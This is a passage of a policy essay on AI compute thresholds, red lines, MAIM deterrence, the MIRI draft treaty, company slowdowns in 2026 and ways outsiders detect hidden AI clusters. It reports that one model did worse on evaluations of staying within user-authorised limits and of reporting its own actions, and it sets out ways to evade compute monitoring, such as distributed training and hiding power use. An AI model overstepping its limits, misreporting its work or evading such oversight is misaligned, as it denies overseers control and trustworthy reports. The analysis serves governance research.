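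American thresholds have been ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold later that year in a law that requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

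If a threshold leads only to paperwork and tests, a false alarm costs a company some time and money. Legislators could therefore choose a rough measure without first proving that models above the line were dangerous. The MIRI researchers attach much harsher consequences to much lower numbers:

| Operations used in training | Rule | What crossing the line sets off |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft agreement | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
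| 10²³ | Draft agreement | A ban on further training of older models |
| 10²³ | EU | Basic documentation, for models that generate language, images or video |
| 10²⁴ | Draft agreement | A ban on training new models |
| 10²⁵ | EU | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction and security |
| 10²⁶ | California | Public information and incident reports |

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The agreement would delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which the drafters think might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body would organise inspections.

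Several well-known models had already exceeded the ban's limit of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and the drafters count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The drafters admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They chose a low limit to leave a margin for better algorithms.

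Inspectors can't enforce a limit on operations unless they know where the chips are, so governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and make sure it was in a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running in a faster, less precise mode than the worked example assumes, 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Biden's order also required reporting of clusters, but only from 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

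The lower limit leaves much less room for cheating but is far harder to enforce. The drafters think inspectors could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between the chips. These can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared facility.

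The agreement allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country. But each inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who are promised protection and asylum by the parties.

### Restrictions on research

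The drafters would also restrict research that could make the limits on computing power useless. This covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications could continue. The drafters cite an estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery might let people with a few unmonitored chips do dangerous training.

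Verification would depend on monitoring researchers. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If a country's best AI researchers all left their jobs and stopped publishing, other governments would have reason to ask what they were doing.

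The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the agreement and the hardest to verify. Research can be done without a dedicated building or power supply, and the drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. They cite as a precedent the American law that treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, though the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. Nuclear secrecy also began when few people knew the subject, whereas the basic methods of AI are already in textbooks and around 70,000 people attend the field's leading conferences.

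### What Article XII permits

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Parties may take these actions against countries that never signed as well as those that did. Except in an emergency, a party must first try measures such as trade sanctions, freezing assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or use military force against the hardware.

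The article also requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate, and bars parties from using them to take territory or change a government. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and must stop once the threat has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate. These conditions could make a strike less likely to lead to war, because the target would know it could end the attack by giving up the project.

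The draft agreement calls such self-defence "pre-emptive", but it would mostly be preventive, since the superintelligence would not yet exist. To address the lack of an imminent attack, the agreement's definitions state that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An attacker would therefore need evidence of a forbidden training run, but not that the resulting model would be dangerous.

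The Council must approve a challenge inspection unanimously, whereas a party can launch a Protective Action on its own judgement and the Council reviews it afterwards. A state that could not get permission to inspect a suspicious building might conclude that bombing it was easier to justify under the agreement. Requiring states to request an inspection before using force, except in a real emergency, would reduce that danger, and a suspect's refusal would itself be evidence.

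The precedents cited are the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike the countries most likely to build superintelligence, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

A threshold in operations gets weaker as developers find better algorithms and data, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years a developer needs

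$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

where *C*₀ is the amount needed now. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho's best guess for *g* is 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, and the MIRI drafters use 3. The table shows how long the draft agreement's ban would hold if research continued at each rate. At 10²² operations, a group with 16 H100s could train the model in about a week without declaring anything.

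| Yearly improvement | Operations needed in two years for what takes 10²⁴ now | Time until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Epoch AI, low) | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times (draft agreement) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10²² | 2 years |
| 50 times (Epoch AI, high) | 4 × 10²⁰ | 14 months |

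By Ho's best guess, then, the gap between a banned model and one that nobody monitors would close in two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even higher rate, though it depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. All these estimates are shaky. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and Ho acknowledges that one of his earlier papers may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

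Some evidence also suggests that a cap would slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with an older design and found that their advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress comes from methods that work best at large scale, developers kept below a limit will gain less from those methods. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the draft's threshold for a ban, so the pattern may not hold near that threshold. Ho also thinks much of the improvement came from better data, which would help small models too.

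Regulators can change the threshold, and the draft lets the head of the technical body lower it immediately for 30 days in an emergency. The EU has been slower to change its own. France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to any update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

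Raising the compute threshold suits the EU's purpose of picking out the most advanced models, because their training compute grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). MIRI's purpose is to prevent a particular dangerous ability, so its threshold has to fall as efficiency gains let developers reach that ability with less compute. Suppose both thresholds started at the same number. After two years of fivefold annual growth and tenfold annual efficiency gains, the EU's should be 25 times higher and MIRI's 100 times lower, so a single legal threshold would be wrong for at least one of the two purposes.

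### What a count of operations misses

Developers can also shift computing power to uses that a threshold doesn't count. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to that analysis, OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. The EU's total includes those later stages, and the draft has a separate limit for them. Neither total includes the computing power used to run a finished model, even though letting a model work on a problem for longer can also improve its answers.

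Running models matters more now than it did in August 2025, when the drafters judged that existing AI systems didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Chips used only to run models can now help design the next one, so inspectors would have to find out what the AI systems on them were working on. Counting chips also understates how much of this work is possible. A November 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Publications* page found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

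Another way around a threshold is to spread training over many small sites. If a cluster of 16 H100s needs two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, nine such clusters could do it in about three months, provided they lost no efficiency by working at a distance. The nine clusters would cost $4.5 million at 2025 prices, which a company or a criminal group could easily afford. The draft forbids owners to link small clusters for this purpose, but inspectors would have to find them first. Slow connections between sites are currently a serious obstacle, which is why the draft seeks to stop research on overcoming it.

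DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 is the best-known case of a surprise to people who were watching hardware. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that R1 cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which the Chinese company credited partly to better algorithms. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not expected it. Arnold concludes that governments should follow new algorithms, model designs and data methods as closely as chips and data centres.

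R1 is a strong argument against watching only the largest clusters, but a weaker one against compute thresholds in general. The MIRI drafters estimate that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than half the EU's threshold but four times the level they would ban. By the Commission's formula, about 1,000 H100s could do that in three months. A lower threshold would have covered R1, but inspectors would have had to find a cluster of about 1,000 chips, and the drafters start to doubt that inspectors could do so at about that size. Arnold's additional signs are even harder to observe, because an algorithm leaves no trace until somebody publishes, leaks or uses it.

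### Earlier signs are weaker evidence

Moving a trigger earlier makes the crossing easier to see and gives more time to respond, but it also means that many more harmless projects will cross it. Suppose that one project in the world is going to become intolerable, and that it crosses every line on the way. The numbers of projects below are invented:

| Trigger | Projects that cross it | Chance that any one of them is the dangerous project |
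|---|---|---|
| Owning more than 16 advanced chips | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | 100 | 1% |
| Letting AI do most of the research | 5 | 20% |

A government that attacked at the second line would be wrong 99 times in 100. In Arnold's example of such a mistake, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. If they waited for clearer evidence, they might miss a new algorithm that gave China the lead. A government that fears domination will worry more about missing a real danger than about a false alarm, so it may attack on weak evidence.

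An agreement can make a training run better evidence of its owner's intentions without changing the compute threshold. Today a run of 10²⁴ operations reveals almost nothing about those intentions, because dozens of companies have done one for ordinary commercial reasons. If every country had banned such runs and inspectors could approve exceptions, an honest developer would have no reason to do one in secret. A hidden run would then be good evidence that somebody meant to break the rules, even if it revealed nothing about the model. This is the best defence of the drafters' presumption, but it works only for states that accepted the ban. A country that never signed might do the same run for ordinary commercial reasons, yet Article XII would allow an attack on it too.

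The burden of the ban would fall mostly on people who were never going to build anything dangerous. The drafters acknowledge that the world would give up some useful AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. They think the ban is still worth it because they consider the danger of extinction so high. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower could accept the EU's duties at 10²⁵ operations and still reject a ban at 10²⁴.

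The drafters considered acting at an even earlier stage by dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others years to notice and respond. But everyone would lose the services that run on those chips today. The drafters chose to keep the chips under inspection, although a government that expelled the inspectors would already have the hardware to start training at once.

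## How precisely to draw the line and what crossing it sets off

A developer can make a limit on automation or computing power ineffective without hiding anything, by approaching it in steps too small for anyone to risk a crisis over. Strategists call this *salami slicing*. In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated it with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little further, each step differing little from what his parents have just tolerated.

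Delaney describes how the United States could slowly add chips and enlarge its AI training runs so that China never sees a clear jump. Suppose that each step adds 10 units of expected harm to the rival, and that responding would do the rival 100 units of harm. Eleven steps together justify a response, but a rival that compares each step only with the one before will never act. It could measure from a fixed starting point, but a government that has tolerated ten steps will find it hard to explain why the eleventh justifies an attack.

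Measurement error gives the developer more room to dispute whether it has crossed the line. If a rule limited AI's share of research to 50% and inspectors could measure that share only to within 10 percentage points, the developer could dispute any reading between 40% and 60%. At Anthropic, the share rose by about five points a month between March and August 2026. At that pace, the dispute could last four months, the time it would take the share to rise from 40% to 60%.

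A line defined by a single event, such as publishing a model's weights, is harder to cross gradually, because a company has either published them or it hasn't. But developers can still cross a line against publishing *dangerous* models in small steps, by publishing a slightly more capable model every few months.

### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

People who build these systems disagree about whether a fixed line would help. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found the researchers through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, and nine were at universities. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a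 big response" from developers or governments, and asked whether automated AI research needed one.

Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so most of those who doubted red lines still took the danger seriously. The group disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw difficulties with specification, enforcement and timing.

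It is hard to write a rule that is both precise and closely tied to the danger it is meant to prevent. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes," one forecasting researcher said. A ban on models that score above 80% on a certain programming test would be easy to check, but a company might automate its research with a model that scores 75%. Banning "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but inspectors would have no agreed way to measure it.

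A researcher at a frontier company expected verifying compliance to be "a nightmare". Participants also noted that self-improvement is a broad idea, which might include even optimising a compiler, the program that translates code for a machine. Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

One objection was that a line could be set too early as easily as too late. A researcher expected AI to reach any near-term threshold without much happening, which would make the rule look "pretty silly".

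Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often unprompted. The most common suggestions were mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, more visibility into the models they use internally, and meaningful human oversight. Reports would let governments adjust as the evidence came in, which appeals to people unsure how the technology will develop. They would also cover models that never reach the public. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

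The study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they did not choose at random, and about one in seven took part. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude helped sort the answers. The interviews took place before the acceleration of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

Reporting would help against salami slicing because it records a baseline. But a government with reports and no rule has to decide every time whether the latest increase is worth acting on, and a patient developer can exploit that. A former frontier-company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and that trustworthiness is valuable when officials are under pressure to allow one more step.

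### The case for a vague line

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable", which constrain people without a definition. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law unusually fragile because it mostly avoids such words.

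The comparison with tax law is the strongest of these, because it matches salami slicing. An exact rule lets a taxpayer arrange a transaction so that it just complies, and an exact threshold would let a developer do the same with a training run. "Reasonable" is a less convincing example. The word works in law because a court eventually decides what it meant in a particular case and later defendants can read the judgment, but no court does this for two rival states. The power grid is weak evidence too, since a rival may have spared it for other reasons, and states carry out many smaller cyberattacks that bring no such response.

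Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet must do before NATO shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond. The example is persuasive, but it shows only partial restraint, because Russian aircraft still sometimes enter NATO airspace. NATO may be able to tolerate a few intrusions, but a single successful superintelligence project could be enough to cause the harm that deterrence was meant to prevent.

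Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague. A threat to attack over "AGI" would not shape anyone's expectations, because people disagree about what the term means. They argue that if talks failed to clarify a rough line, the first mild acts of sabotage would show that a rival had gone too far.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal, doubted that the threat would deter a determined state even if that state believed it. In their view, halting a programme "would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering the attack, because the state loses the programme either way. If, for example, sabotage has a 70% chance of succeeding, a state that carries on still has a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence, while a state that halts has none. On that reasoning, the threat works only if an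 attack would harm the state more than losing the programme would. They also feared that a state with poor intelligence about its rival would attack too early.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a programme. States could tie their threats to especially dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, to push rivals towards safer ones. A state that complied would keep most of its AI industry, which answers the objection about costs. But it could comply only if it knew which methods were safe, so their best answer to RAND depends on a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous methods.

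Two of the RAND critics have since favoured approaches that depend less on where a state draws the line. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack over it. This approach conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage.

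### Can a hidden line restrain anyone?

A simple model with invented numbers shows when an unknown line restrains a developer and when it fails. Progress towards full automation runs from 0 to 100, and each point is worth 1 unit to the developer. A rival will attack if progress reaches a certain level between 20 and 80. The developer doesn't know which level and considers them all equally likely. If attacked, the developer would lose 40 units.

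A developer that has reached *x* unharmed, with *x* between 20 and 80, faces this risk from the next point:

$$\text{expected loss} = \frac{40}{80 - x}$$

At 20, the developer's expected loss from going one step further is about 0.67 units, less than the 1 unit it would gain, so it continues. At 40, the expected loss equals the gain and it stops. If the rival had announced a line at 50, the developer would have gone almost to 50, so in this case the hidden line stops it sooner. But this depends on the size of the loss. If an attack caused a loss of only 20 units, the developer would go on to 60, further than it would have gone with the announced line.

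If the developer instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is bluffing and would never attack, the risk from the next point falls to 40/(140 − *x*). This stays below 1 up to 80, so the developer never stops. The developer also grows more confident that the rival is bluffing as it advances without a response. If it reaches 50, it should put the chance of a bluff at two-thirds.

Uncertainty about where a line is can restrain a developer, but a threat it thinks may be empty restrains it much less. A vague line tends to create doubt about the threat as well as the line's location, because a state that has never said what it would attack over can let each step pass without breaking its word. The mild early sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would help by showing that the threat was real.

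The model also assumes that whoever takes the next step knows about the threat and would be harmed by ignoring it. In the United States, private companies take most of those steps. Their engineers may never have heard of a line set by China, and much of the harm from a conflict would fall on other people. An American government that wanted to avoid an attack would have to turn China's vague line into a clear rule for American companies.

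### How likely the threat is to work

Delaney tried to put numbers on the whole argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage. Each estimate assumes that the previous statement is true:

| Statement | Estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
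| The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Because each figure is conditional on the one before, the multiplication is valid even if the three are related. But the result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 39% if every estimate were 10 points higher and 15% if every one were 10 points lower.

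Delaney counts the lack of clear red lines as one reason to doubt the second statement, along with China's fear of escalation and the novelty of attacking civilian AI projects. Clearer lines could help, but even if China were certain to act, the product would rise only to 42%, because China might not see the danger and the United States might not back down.

The 70% figure may be too high. In Field and colleagues' interviews, participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. One commenter on Delaney's essay thought Chinese leaders would find the idea too outlandish to risk a war over. Another put the chance that milder sabotage would succeed at about 60%, partly because China tends to seek strategic parity and might interfere for that reason alone.

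### The escalation ladder

MAIM's *escalation ladder* starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities, so a crossed line does not lead straight to an airstrike. Delaney's version ends in the use of nuclear weapons, though Delaney considers each higher level much less likely than the one below. Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty also puts milder measures before force.

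Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the lower levels of escalation to signal growing discomfort with a rival's project and willingness to go further, while leaving time to negotiate. But covert sabotage is a poor signal of where the line is, because the project's owner may mistake it for a fault or blame somebody else.

They also think that if a rival responded by hardening its AI projects against attack and refusing inspections, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence. Refusing inspections would be evidence of this, but hardening is more difficult to interpret, because a careful company also needs strong security to keep its models from criminals and terrorists. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM might advise companies against pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could still watch and disrupt them. Strong security could therefore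 make a project safer under the weapons trigger but also look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

### What companies did in 2026

The measures that AI companies took in 2026 were far milder than any step above espionage on that ladder. In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits the user had authorised and one of how it reported what it had done.

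If each model may behave slightly worse than the last, standards can slip a long way over several releases. A rule that no model may behave worse than the last prevents this salami slicing. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "the bar" which rule OpenAI used. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

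In November, the month Anthropic declared its acceleration threshold met, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

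Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The waiting period is a clever answer to salami slicing. In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from routine uses of AI to models that build their successors without people. The waiting period imposes a modest delay after each new model's training run ends, which is an event with a date, so no one has to identify where on that spectrum the danger begins. Its weakness is that it covers only models that advance the frontier. A company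 could make many small improvements and say that none was large enough to count, unless the rule compared each model with the last one that had gone through the waiting period.

### Weeks of delay, days of effect

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the group's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, though this may be slightly too low. They can both be right, because a company whose next product is six weeks late may lose customers while its existing models can still be used for research.

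The waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs:

| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. They attribute the modest result to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. For the longer period, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. The estimated delays would be shorter if developers could avoid the wait by splitting improvements into smaller steps (salami slicing).

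In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. He optimistically imagines six more generations of Claude during a recursion. Even if every generation lost the full 14 days, the total would be 84 days.

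Competition explains much of this caution. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, makes the same point about countries. The signatories said the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

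### Amodei's plan for government power

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to make all frontier companies slow down together. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

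The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The power to block internal use matters most for automated research, because that research needs no public release. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

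"Unacceptable risk" is as vague as any term in MAIM, but it would work more like "reasonable" in ordinary law, which courts clarify case by case. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The June directive against Anthropic's models lacked such a process. If officials had to give reasons, each decision would show companies more clearly where the line was, and a company that disagreed could contest the order instead of retaliating.

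Lifland supports giving the government this power, though he expects judgements to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He also thinks a domestic slowdown cannot make the risk very small, because that would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

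### Why a mild response needs less evidence

These responses differ enormously in what a mistake would cost:

| Response | What sets it off | Who decides | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model, as OpenAI did | Poor results on alignment tests | The developer | Lost sales until a better model is ready |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | The developer | Two weeks of slower research |
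| Blocking a model under Amodei's plan | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | A government agency | Lost sales and research until the agency lifts the order |
| Physical attack under MAIM | A rival's bid for superintelligence | A rival state | Destruction abroad and possibly war |

Let *p* be the chance that a project really is dangerous, *B* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the response if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

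$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose a two-week pause does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false and prevents 20 units if it is real. The developer should then pause whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. If an attack does 1,000 units of harm when the alarm is false and prevents 500 when it is real, the attacker should be at least 67% sure. These figures are invented, but any reasonable ones would also require more certainty for an attack than for a pause. A pause that does little harm can still fail the test if it prevents almost none, which is why the forecasts of 2 to 3 days matter.

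A reversible response also allows time to gather better evidence. Suppose a developer pauses after each of 100 alarms, of which 5 are real, and uses the time for further tests. If the tests clear nine in ten of the harmless projects and miss none of the dangerous ones, about 15 projects remain, and a third of those are dangerous. The alarms that justified the pauses were weak evidence, but the test results are strong enough for a government to consider blocking the remaining 15. If a state had bombed all 100 projects in response to the alarms, it would have hit 95 harmless ones and been unable to undo the damage.

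Developers and their governments can act early on uncertain triggers and become stricter as the evidence improves. A rival state has fewer options. It can negotiate, spy or impose sanctions at fairly low risk, but it can't pause another country's training run for two weeks while it checks its information. To stop the run, it would have to use sabotage or force.

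## How much warning an outsider gets

Outsiders who want to stop a project first have to find out what it is doing. Early evidence, such as a building site or a large order of chips, shows how much the project could compute but not what it will build. Evidence about what its AI can do usually comes later, from the company or people inside it.

### Buildings and electricity

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images, which outsiders can collect without anyone's permission, reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size is recognisable because it needs large cooling towers, which are rare on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller clusters are harder to identify, because 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit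 in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, since the 10 MW figure comes from a single study, whose image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

Satellites are best at following construction. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so analysts can see a new one long before it runs. They can also use the images to check companies' claims. In April 2025 the builder of a large data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but images suggest they were only nearing completion in August.

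Images cannot show which chips are inside a building or what those chips are doing. Even estimates of power are rough. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI's method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. Epoch AI now tracks 96 large AI data centres this way.

Electricity use can expose much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, about the most that MIRI's draft agreement would leave undeclared, draw 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most use more power by day than at night, whereas a training cluster runs around the clock. Of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as even as a training cluster's. Utilities have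 caught hidden users this way before. British Columbia's power company compared the electricity entering each area with what its meters recorded, and cut theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of the growers' sites used about as much power as 16 H100s would.

A careful owner could hide a cluster's power use by putting it behind a factory's electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the factory must use at least five times as much power as the cluster. Completing 10²⁷ operations covertly at one site within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide that. Smaller clusters could be hidden at far more sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would have to make around 30,000 visits a year, comparable to the number of American workplace-safety inspections.

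Parshall aims to find covert projects within two years because a longer run would not be worth starting. A project that began later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. This reasoning assumes that an agreement has already slowed progress. If a company were automating its research, two years would be much too long.

Grid monitoring suits a government checking its own territory, or a treaty body with access to its members' utilities, but a rival state can't put meters on another country's grid. Parshall also leaves out power that never enters the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of verification methods, notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. A government could therefore power a large secret cluster without using the grid.

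### Where the chips went

Sales records also give early warning, since a company has to acquire chips before it can train on them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each.

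Ownership records don't show where chips are or what they are used for. Companies rent chips to one another, and smugglers use shell companies to hide the real buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

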